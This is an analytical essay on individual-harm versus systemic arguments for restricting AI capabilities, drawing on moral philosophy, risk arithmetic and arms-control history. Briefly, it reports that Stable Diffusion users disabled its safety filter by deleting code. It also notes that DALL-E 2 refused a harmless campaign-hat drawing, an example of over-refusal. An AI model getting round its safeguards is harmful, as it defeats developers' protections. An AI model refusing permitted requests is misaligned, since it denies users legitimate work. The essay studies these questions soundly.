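# Arguments for restricting AI capabilities: harm in each use and systemic effects

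## What is the difference between harm in each use and systemic effects?

Governments, companies and professional bodies all restrict technologies. For example, states have banned some weapons, regulators license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and AI companies withhold certain abilities of their most capable models. People who argue for such limits give two different kinds of reason, often in the same speech. One is the harm a single use does to someone. A forged nude photograph humiliates the woman it depicts, even if nobody ever forges another. The other is the harm that follows once many people use a technology, or merely have it, because rivals start to race each other or attacks become easier to carry out.

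An *individual-harm argument* is a claim that each use of a capability, or a typical use, harms or wrongs someone, regardless of what others do. A *systemic-effects argument* is a claim that many uses of a capability, or its mere availability, cause harm that no single use explains. ("Systemic" has its ordinary sense here, not the legal sense of "systemic risk" in European Union law.) One victim can be enough to establish an individual harm, but evidence for a systemic effect usually has to come from a trend or a forecast.

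### Two tests

An objection that would still stand if the capability were only ever used once is an individual-harm argument (the *one-use test*). An objection that would still stand if every use, judged alone, were acceptable is a systemic-effects argument (the *acceptable-uses test*).

If a man makes a realistic sexual image of a colleague without her consent, the objection holds even if no other such image exists. Every use would be acceptable only if everyone depicted had consented, and then there would be nothing left to object to.

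One objection to large numbers of fake political videos is that viewers will stop believing any footage, including genuine footage. A single video cannot cause this, but many together can, even if each is harmless because its maker labels it as satire and the few dozen people who watch it get the joke. Someone who has seen hundreds of convincing fakes still has good reason to doubt the next clip, which may be real. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives reduced trust in online sources as an example of a harm so diffuse that it may be difficult to hold any one company liable. In practice, some of the videos would also defame a candidate, and objecting to those is an individual-harm argument, so the same technology can face both kinds of objection.

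Harm in each use does not become systemic just because it happens many times. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, noted that a commercial language model could write 750 words for $0.002, which makes it cheap to send personalised fraudulent emails on a huge scale. Each email is still an attempt to defraud its recipient, and a million of them are a million individual harms. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls such a sum "collective harm" and reserves "societal harm" for damage to an interest that society holds as a whole.

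One of her examples, a biased facial recognition system, shows a gap in the tests. The system wrongs the people of colour it misidentifies, but everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. The objection that the system makes society less equal fails both tests, because one misidentification does not make a society unequal, and the system would create no inequality if every identification were fair. The argument is still systemic by definition, since no single use explains the harm, even though stopping the individual wrongs would end it. So any argument that passes the acceptable-uses test is systemic, but some systemic arguments fail it.

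### Wrong acts and bad results

Some individual-harm arguments concern acts that are *wrong in themselves*, meaning they would be wrong even if their results were good. If the man with the fake image keeps it on his own computer and nobody ever finds it, it is hard to name a bad result, but many people would still say he has wronged his colleague. The claim that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity is also an argument of this kind. Other individual-harm arguments rest on results, as when a false facial recognition match leads the police to arrest an innocent man.

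A more accurate system would at least partly answer the objection about false arrests, but no gain in accuracy would answer an objection to the act itself. Because the second objection rests on a moral premise, evidence also won't persuade an opponent who rejects that premise. Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including the breach of a right, so her definition covers both cases.

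### Five systemic effects

*Racing* means that rivals move faster or take more risk than each would choose alone, for fear of falling behind. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe how greater competition in AI development strengthens the incentive to underinvest in safety and security. This can happen even if no developer wants it and each is responding sensibly to the others.

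*Proliferation* is the spread of a capability to more states, groups or people. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, describes one way this happens, through software developers' custom of publishing their work. When a company releases a model that anyone can download, hostile states get it on the same day as hobbyists, and a little further training can remove its safeguards. A serious reply, which Kilian attributes to Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, is that controlling distribution concentrates power in a few hands. This is also a systemic-effects argument, but against restriction.

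A technology can also lower the *threshold for using force*, the point at which a government becomes willing to attack. Whittlestone and Clarke give the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. If AI makes hidden launch sites easier to find, that confidence weakens and conflict becomes more likely. They add that automated military decisions could escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene, much as trading algorithms caused a trillion-dollar stock market crash over about 36 minutes in 2010.

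The *skill threshold* is the knowledge, money and equipment a person needs to cause a given harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, that AI could greatly expand the pool of people able to do severe damage, for instance by walking an amateur through acquiring and deploying a dangerous pathogen. This differs from proliferation, which concerns how many people hold a capability. Lowering the threshold fits the tests less neatly than the other effects do, because a biological attack is clearly an individual wrong. The argument is still systemic because it is an objection to making the capability generally available when nearly every conversation about virology is innocent and nobody can reliably identify the exceptions.

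Finally, in *slow accumulation*, small and often lawful uses build up. Smuha compares this to pollution, where one discharge may be fairly benign but the practice as a whole ruins a river. Kilian's example is the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems. Each handover is efficient, but over time people and institutions are left with a narrower range of options than before. In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for Sweden's National Board of Trade, Heidi Lund argues that EU rules miss such cumulative effects because they concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm. Moral philosophers have long debated whether individually acceptable acts can add up to a serious wrong.

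### A borderline case: tiny chances of catastrophe

Some acts are almost always harmless but very occasionally cause terrible harm. Shah and colleagues mention "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Scientists warned of its dangers in 2024. The paper suggests that, without that warning, an AI system doing research might have created mirror life without recognizing the risk.

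Suppose an experiment has one chance in 100,000 of killing ten million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths. Someone who judges acts by expected harm would forbid even one such experiment, and their reason would be an individual-harm argument. Someone who judges acts by what will almost certainly happen would consider one experiment harmless and worry only when many laboratories run it. If they run it 100,000 times, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. This second person's argument looks systemic, although the facts about each experiment are the same.

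When an act only risks harm, its classification depends on how much risk is acceptable. At these numbers, the danger seems better described as harm in each use. Each experiment is dangerous whatever other laboratories do, and the expected deaths from many experiments are the sum of the expected deaths from each. In the flood of videos, by contrast, the loss of trust comes from the combination. But if the odds were one in ten trillion, the expected toll of an experiment would be a millionth of a death, about the risk people accept on a long car journey. It would then be hard to object to any one experiment, and only the number of experiments could be a reason for restriction.

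### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is the best-known attempt to look beyond individual acts when assessing AI risk. Analysts at the time mostly divided the risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies such as better engineering or punishing the culprit. They proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which looks at how technology shapes people's incentives and surroundings.

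Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped cause a war that few wanted. The trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risks by imagining that one agent had behaved differently. If the level of risk would stay much the same, the risk comes from the structure. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

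Competition and other structural pressures also affect how AI systems are built. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. It had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

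The same event can be both an accident and a structural failure. Clarke and Whittlestone argue in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is a way of looking at any risk rather than a category of risks. Asking what share of AI risk is structural therefore makes little sense. In a later comment, one of the two doubted that the categories help much at all. Things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture.

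Others worry that the labels affect who gets blamed. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better. He also objects that "misuse" suggests a villain, when the person responsible is more likely to be somewhat selfish and willing to accept a small risk to everyone for a large private gain. Krueger thinks most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, like climate change. Rohin Shah, later the first-named author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that "structural" is the term that excuses people, because it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Krueger partly agreed, but still feared that talk of accidents leads people to ask developers to be more careful and to overlook the pressures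 that discourage care. Both seem right about the words they dislike, but a structural cause does not excuse individuals, such as the Uber engineers who turned off the brake while working under pressure.

Dafoe co-authored the 2025 Google DeepMind paper, which groups AI risks into four overlapping areas according to the remedies they call for: misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. The paper leaves structural risks out of scope because they often require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply.

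These schemes don't match the distinction between individual harm and systemic effects exactly, because they sort causes of harm, while the distinction sorts reasons for restriction. Racing, slow accumulation and a lower threshold for using force fall mostly under structure. Accidents mostly supply individual-harm arguments, and misuse supplies arguments of both kinds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts both humiliating sexual images and large-scale disinformation campaigns under "Malicious actors & misuse". Shah and colleagues also treat the lower skill threshold, a systemic effect, as misuse, so their paper devotes much of its length to it despite setting aside structural risks.

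### Restricting a use, a product or a capability

A legislature that wants fewer fake sexual images can restrict a *use* by forbidding people to make or share them, whatever the software. It can restrict a *product* by banning or regulating a particular thing on the market, such as an app that removes clothing from photographs. Or it can restrict a *capability* by trying to keep the ability to make such images from existing or spreading, through rules on what developers train models to do, who gets access to the models, or who may buy the necessary chips.

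Arguments based on harm in each use naturally support restrictions on use, because the wrongful act can be banned without restricting anything else. They also support restricting a whole product when nearly everything people do with it is wrongful. Arguments about proliferation or a lower skill threshold support restrictions on capabilities, because the damage may be irreparable by the time a forbidden use is discovered.

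Harm in individual uses can also justify a capability restriction by itself. For example, OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. It had a practical reason to restrict the model's capabilities, because safety filters can be removed. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, a rival model that people could run themselves, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Anderljung and Hazell, who report both cases, also describe the American controls on chip exports to China of October 2022 as partly a response to surveillance and human rights abuses, which are harms to individuals.

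Capability restrictions have a greater downside because they also affect people who meant no harm. Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", and they would accept such restrictions only where other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted method exists. Even an output filter can block harmless requests. DALL-E 2, for example, refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Removing a dangerous ability from a trained model would be more precise, but Shah and colleagues reported in 2025 that this was still technically hard to achieve and might damage useful abilities too. Developers often restrict access instead.

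Harm that builds up slowly is rarely an argument for a ban, since there may be no use, product or capability that anyone wants to eliminate. It also goes unchallenged in court because, as Smuha points out, people may not know an AI system has harmed them, may find the harm too small to sue over, or may have consented to it in exchange for convenience. Her proposals borrow from environmental law: published impact assessments, a public body that monitors effects on society, and rights to challenge official decisions without proof of personal injury.

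In a race, a country or company that restricts only itself leaves its rivals free to continue and may fall behind. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put it at a disadvantage. The risk of racing is therefore an argument for agreements between rivals, which may limit uses, products or capabilities. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that such agreements require a common definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations.

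## Can acts that are each acceptable add up to serious harm?

A purely systemic argument for limiting acts that are each acceptable on their own works only if such acts can add up to serious harm. Overfishing and traffic jams seem to be examples. But some philosophers think that whenever many acts together do serious harm, at least some of them were already wrong, because each of those did a small harm or carried a small risk. If they are right, people overlooked the harm or risk in individual uses.

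Most of this debate is about consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, since a consequentialist seems to have no objection to an act that changes nothing. People who reject consequentialism usually still care about results, so they face the problem too.

### The harmless torturers

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the classic case. In the "Bad Old Days", a thousand torturers have one victim each. Every day, each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

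Parfit thinks each torturer still acts as wrongly as he used to, and gives two possible explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer then adds a tiny amount of suffering to each of a thousand people, and the total equals what he once inflicted on one. The other is that, even if no torturer harms anyone by himself, his act is wrong because he knows it is part of a set of acts that together cause great suffering, and he expects enough of the others to take part.

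Parfit uses an example of a benefit to argue that harms and benefits can be real even if nobody notices them. A thousand helpers each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Suppose a man who is already getting a tenth of a pint cannot notice so small an addition, and that an addition he cannot notice cannot relieve his thirst. Then his thirst is as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. A man who drinks a whole pint would be no better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

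In 1984 he nevertheless preferred to base his argument on what the torturers do together, because fewer people would dispute it. He imagined a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes and only one torturer comes to work and presses his button once. Many people think this torturer does nothing wrong. If they are right, the effects of a single press cannot explain why pressing the button is wrong on an ordinary day.

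Parfit (1988) changed his mind four years later. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, he replaced the lone torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, who is offered a turn on the machines. His uncle tells him that lightning has already half-primed them. If the uncle is lying and other torturers primed them, the nephew is acting with a group. If it was lightning, he is acting alone. The victims feel the same either way, and Parfit thought the moral objection was the same too. He now held that the effects of single acts were enough to explain every case.

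If the later Parfit is right, each torturer does serious harm, spread across many victims, so the case is not an example of acceptable acts adding up. Parfit thinks people overlook such harms in ordinary life as well. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus may save some time but delay a thousand others by two seconds each. None of them has much to complain about, but together they lose more than half an hour.

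### Does some act always trigger the harm?

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also defends judging acts one by one, but finds the idea of unnoticeable pain hard to take seriously. Suppose a torturer's victim says he feels no pain when all the switches are off and agony when a thousand are on. If someone asked him after each switch was turned on, his answer would have to change somewhere, even if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. The switch turned on just before that change must have affected how he felt. Kagan concludes that in all such cases some acts trigger the harm, and that we don't know whether ours is one of them.

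His main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. He assumes that the bird suffers more than the customer gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. The butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and each order causes 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken suffering. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger in the same proportion.

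Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on being the 25th to buy. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. If 67 people buy one, no single customer could have changed the order, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates after 66 sales. With no information about the total, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25.

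If *n* similar acts do a total harm *B* and a total good *g*, Kagan's reasoning gives each act an expected harm of *B/n* and a benefit of *g/n*. If the acts together do more harm than good, each act's expected harm would then be greater than its benefit. Anyone who judges acts by their expected results would have to call each one unacceptable, so there would be no cases in which a purely systemic argument applied.

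### When one act has less effect than the average

That conclusion depends on the expected effect of one act equaling the average effect of all of them. Nefsky (2018), in *Consumer Choice and Collective Impact*, disputes both numbers behind it. A farm that sells 1,000 fewer chickens than it expected may cut production by less than 1,000 and look for new customers. The chance that one purchase is decisive also need not be 1 in 1,000.

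Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives an example in which the chance is far lower. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. The 18,001st sale would therefore trigger 5,000 more shirts. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, its chance of triggering the increase would have to be 1 in 5,000. A customer who knows Richard's sales history should think the chance is much smaller and expect a purchase to have almost no effect.

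Budolfson thinks real supply chains work in much the same way. Shops and wholesalers sell some of their leftover meat for dog food, and this slack absorbs small changes in demand before they reach the farm. Kagan's estimate of 1 in 25 is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the butcher's business, but buyers often know more. Gunnemyr also objects that a threshold may exist without anyone being able to perceive it. If only felt differences matter morally, crossing such a threshold may cause no morally relevant harm.

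Hedden (2020), in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack moves the thresholds further apart but doesn't remove them, so an effect that becomes less likely may also become larger. He also points out that lower profits this year can drive some ranchers out of business later. But he concedes that no argument from first principles can settle the matter, and that people who know they are far from a threshold may have almost no expected effect.

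Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, use a market estimate that farms produce about 0.76 extra chickens for each extra chicken people buy. If a million scattered purchases lead to 760,000 more chickens, the expected effects of those purchases must average 0.76 chickens each. Some purchases may have an expected effect far below that average, for example when the buyer is a shop worker who knows the store's ordering policy, but not all of them can, and an ordinary customer has no reason to think theirs does.

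For chickens, this seems a good answer, and it is a better argument for Kagan's verdict than his own. But it does not show that his general claim is true. About 15,000 customers a month keep Richard in business. He would stop printing if they all left, but any one of them could leave without affecting what he prints. If his shirts did serious damage, the customers would together sustain it through purchases that each had almost no expected effect. So acceptable acts can add up to serious harm, at least when there are comfortably more of them than the harm requires. To tell whether a particular technology is like the chickens or the shirts, we need to know how it works, not just that its effects are systemic.

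### "Someone else would have done it anyway"

Richard's customers could say in their defence that the shirts would exist without them. People often make the same defence when a rival or a stranger would have taken their place, and it is sometimes sound. Kagan imagines learning from a reliable informant that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. A 67th purchase would change nothing for the chickens, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to it unless it influences other people. In his 1984 book, Parfit applies the same logic to a choice between saving one person's life and saving another person's arm. If someone else will certainly save the life and nobody else can save the arm, you should save the arm.

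Chappell (2020), in *When is inefficacy objectionable*, says it is correct to excuse people when everyone else is determined to cause the harm whatever they do. Their sacrifice would achieve nothing, and the fault lies with the others.

But this defence works only if the person has good reason to be nearly certain that their act makes no difference. In Parfit's draft, two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If neither knew about the other, each deserves blame for trying to kill, even though the victim would have died anyway. If they agreed on the shooting beforehand, each made the other's shot more likely, so neither can use the other's shot as an excuse. And when refraining requires no sacrifice, even a slight chance that enough other people will also refrain is a reason to refrain.

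The defense that someone else would have done the harm anyway also requires that the substitute would have done as much harm, just as soon. A factory owner who says a competitor would have polluted the river anyway is still responsible for the pollution before the competitor would have opened. Companies face a similar question when they assess an AI model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what existing tools already allow.

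An act that is wrong in itself is still wrong even if someone else would have done exactly the same thing. Budolfson gives the example of joining a group assault, which violates the victim's rights whether or not it changes the outcome. Likewise, a man who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague is still in the wrong even if someone else in the office was about to make one.

Each competitor in a race may be right that the others would have gone ahead whatever it did. That reasoning does not apply to a government with authority over all of them, because its decision affects the whole group at once.

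### Tiny risks taken many times

Some acts add up in a simpler way, because each carries a small risk of disaster. Parfit's 1984 example is a nuclear engineer who ignores any risk of one in a million. If many reactors each have many components, and each component has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, engineers will soon have run the risk a million times.

The chance of at least one disaster is easy to derive. Call the risk in each trial *p*. The chance that one trial goes safely is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them go safely is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disaster is whatever remains:

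1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million and there are a million trials, this comes to about 63%, the same as in the earlier example of 100,000 experiments that each carry a one-in-100,000 risk. Ten thousand trials would give about 1%, and three million about 95%.

This result depends heavily on the risks being independent. Suppose every trial uses the same component design, and the only danger is a one-in-a-million chance that the design has a flaw that causes disaster in every trial. The chance of any disaster stays at one in a million, however many trials are run. At the other extreme, if someone hides a bomb in one of a million boxes and people open them all, each box carries a one-in-a-million risk but an explosion is certain.

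Guessing *p* causes two further problems. First, the guess may be wrong. If the true risk is one in 100,000, a million independent trials make a disaster almost certain, but if it is one in ten million, the chance is only about 9.5%. Second, an average can hide the real uncertainty. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that a procedure is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that it carries a risk of one in 100,000. Their average estimate is one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster in a million trials is about 10%, not the 63% that a known one-in-a-million risk would give, because the procedure is probably perfectly safe.

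| A million trials, with an average risk of one in a million each | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected number of disasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent trials with a known risk | 63% | 1 |
| One possible flaw shared by all trials | 0.0001% | 1 |
| One bomb among a million boxes | 100% | 1 |
| 90% chance of no risk, 10% chance of one in 100,000 | 10% | 1 |

The expected number of disasters is the same in every row, so a regulator who only wants to minimise expected deaths can ignore how the trials are related, provided each disaster would kill the same number of people. But if a single disaster would be irreversible, the difference between 10% and 63% matters a lot. The true risk is also hard to learn from experience. It takes about three million safe trials to be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, and if *p* were exactly one in a million, that many trials would probably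 cause a disaster.

### Rules where nobody is to blame

A legislature can make a rule without first finding anyone guilty. In his draft, Parfit says that a group can act wrongly even though each member does the best he can given what the others do, but that only individuals can deserve blame. Walsh goes further and argues that individuals do nothing wrong in cases like climate change and consumer choice. That would make it harder to persuade shoppers to change their habits, but it leaves the case for regulation largely intact, because lawmakers choose between patterns of behaviour and can consider the combined effect of all the acts. This is one reason to agree with Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, that judging by overall results suits public officials better than private individuals.

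Kagan's example of a fishing village shows how such a rule could work. The lake can support a fixed catch, and one extra fish doesn't affect whether the stock recovers. If several dozen villagers each take an extra fish, the population collapses and everyone suffers. The village can justify a limit without accusing any fisherman of causing the collapse. But if another village on the same lake ignores the limit, the first village, like a single fisherman, may give up food without saving the stock.

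An effective rule also stops people whose acts would have done no harm. A ban on a million independent trials, each with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, would prevent, on average, one disaster and 999,999 harmless trials. If each trial is worth $100, the ban costs about $100 million and is worthwhile only if a disaster would cost more than that. The same condition applies to banning a single trial, which gives up $100 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. The large number of trials therefore makes the decision more important without making a ban easier to justify.

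But when the harm comes from the combination of acts, as it does on the lake, a limit is better than a ban, because a ban would take away the catch that the lake can support. A limit requires someone to know roughly where the danger begins, divide up the allowance and check that people keep to it. If nobody knows where the danger begins, a cautious limit will be well below that point, and the villagers will give up fish they could safely have caught.

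Losses like these deserve more weight than the losses from banning an act that wrongs someone. A man has no right to make fake sexual images of his colleagues, so his disappointment at a ban counts for little. The villager does nothing wrong by taking an extra fish, so the loss of that fish counts in full against the rule.

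## Which arguments won earlier limits on weapons?

Governments have agreed to limit some weapons because of the harm done in each use and others because of their systemic effects. Campaigners objected to nuclear fallout, blinding lasers and landmines mainly because they harmed individual people, while opponents of missile defences argued that they would speed up an arms race. Each of these limits left a good deal legal.

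| Limit | Main argument for it | What officials acted on | Banned | Still legal | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Fallout makes people ill | Fallout, the spread of nuclear weapons, the arms race | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | 125 states by 2017, but not France or China |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Blinding soldiers is cruel | Cruelty, once the ban was narrow enough | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Lasers that dazzle, measure distance or blind by accident | More than 100 states, including the US, Russia and China |
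| Landmines, 1997 | Mines maim civilians | Harm to civilians, and doubts about the mines' usefulness | Making, storing, transferring or using anti-personnel mines | Anti-vehicle mines | 164 states by 2022, but not the US, Russia or China |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Defences drive an arms race | The arms race, and doubts about cost and effectiveness | Nationwide defences | A few interceptors, and offensive missiles | The US and the Soviet Union; the US left in 2002 |

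### Nuclear tests and fallout

In early 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was almost twice as large as its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died. Researchers later found that American children's baby teeth contained rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bone. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they damaged anyone's health. The National Security Archive (2003) cites a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. A few hundred atmospheric tests took place before the treaty, so the average test may have killed 20 or more Americans. This counts as harm in each use, even though nobody could identify the victims.

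In his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), President John F. Kennedy gave four reasons for a ban. It would ease tension with the Soviet Union, reduce fallout, help stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and slow the arms race. Only the reason about fallout is an individual-harm argument. Kennedy said fallout was "not a statistical issue", because even one death or one malformed baby should concern everyone, and he objected that the tests fouled other nations' air without their consent.

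In private, the systemic arguments mattered a lot to leaders. According to the National Security Archive, one of Kennedy's central motives was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China. He feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried about a West German bomb. Public anger over fallout also mattered to officials because it damaged their countries' reputations. In 1954 President Eisenhower had complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

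In 1959, when American officials were considering a ban on atmospheric tests alone, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pointed out that stopping new nuclear powers would require banning underground tests too. Disagreement over inspections prevented such a ban. An underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year, which the Americans thought too few, and by July 1963 Khrushchev would not accept any. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Tests in the air could be detected from abroad, and Kennedy told senators in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that the treaty prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

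The tests that spread the most fallout were also the easiest to detect, partly because fallout crosses borders, so the treaty's scope doesn't show which argument won. Fear of fallout created much of the demand for a treaty, and the dispute over inspections explains why it didn't ban underground tests.

*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that Kennedy won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

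Kennedy kept the promise, and so did his successors. Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* lists 349 American tests up to the end of 1963 and 683 afterwards, not counting joint tests with Britain. The Soviet Union carried out 221 and then 494. All the later tests were underground. The average number of tests a year rose from about 19 to about 24 for the United States and from about 15 to about 18 for the Soviet Union. Without the treaty there might have been more, since the two countries had set off 175 explosions in 1962 alone and never came close to that again.

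The treaty met the demands of people who worried about fallout. France and China refused to join and carried out another 69 atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980, but the largest source of fallout was gone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) says fallout levels in the American states near the test site fell back towards normal. The treaty did less to limit the spread of weapons. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016), thinks it slowed the spread by making tests more expensive, but India, Pakistan and Israel all signed it and still acquired the bomb.

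Kimball and Boese also argue that the treaty made a complete ban harder to get, because the public lost interest in stopping the remaining tests once the explosions were out of sight. An encyclopedia entry, *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, makes much the same argument, but it lists their article among its sources, so it isn't independent support. Neither offers opinion polls or other direct evidence. Governments did not conclude a complete ban until 1996, which fits the argument, but the dispute over inspections and the armed forces' wish to keep testing could also explain the delay. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, that ban was still not in force in October 2025, because nine states whose ratification it requires had not ratified it. Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

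### Blinding lasers

From the 1960s onwards, armed forces in roughly thirty countries took an interest in lasers. A laser can measure the distance to a target, guide a bomb, disable a tank by burning out its optical sensors, or blind the crew. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe how laser weapons designed to blind people were banned before any army had adopted them.

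Sweden and Switzerland began the effort to ban blinding lasers in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took it up in 1989. It held four meetings of technical, medical and legal experts and tried to persuade governments rather than shame them. It argued that these weapons were cruel to soldiers. The laws of war forbid weapons that cause more suffering than is needed to put a soldier out of action, and a laser could destroy a person's sight in an instant, with no hope of treatment. Opponents replied that it is better to be blinded than killed. Supporters answered that the injury is permanent and often leads to depression and isolation. They also mentioned the cost of caring for blinded veterans, but their main argument did not depend on how many soldiers were blinded.

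The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then gave them up as a matter of national policy and became a leading supporter of one. The United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons designed to blind permanently, while France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare. The narrower version prevailed and became a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in October 1995. The protocol still allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, and lasers aimed at equipment, even if these sometimes permanently blind someone by accident.

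Perhaps the ban on blinding lasers succeeded because armed forces gave up so little by accepting it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of attempts to limit weapons from ancient times onwards, point out that a dazzler can incapacitate an enemy almost as well as a blinding laser. They can't see why being blinded should be worse than being killed, and they attribute the ban's success partly to its narrowness. But they think blinding lasers would have had some military value, and that many armed forces could have built them.

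Neither paper reports that lasers became less useful while the United States was changing its mind, so the ICRC's persuasion probably deserves some of the credit. But the United States had little to lose by agreeing, which better explains why it was open to persuasion and why it accepted a ban on one kind of laser rather than on blinding.

### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes close, and it can do so years after the war has ended. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. A 1980 CCW protocol had required armies to mark minefields and keep them away from civilians, but many armies ignored it.

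In 1992 six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which grew to include more than a thousand. It published photographs of people who had lost limbs, together with data from field hospitals. A single mine was enough to cause each of these injuries. Rosert and Sauer say that the campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims "despite data to the contrary". The campaign also pointed out that mines kept farmers off their land and were very expensive to clear.

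Most armies thought mines were indispensable, so the campaign challenged that belief too. Studies found that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected how wars ended. This was neither an individual-harm argument nor a systemic one, but it made both easier to accept, because a government that believed the studies would expect to lose little by giving up its mines.

The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Only 14 states supported a ban at its 1995 conference. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the CCW. The rules there allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority and gave full voting rights only to states that backed a ban. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. It forbids members to make, store, transfer or use anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, even when fitted with devices that kill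 anyone who tampers with them.

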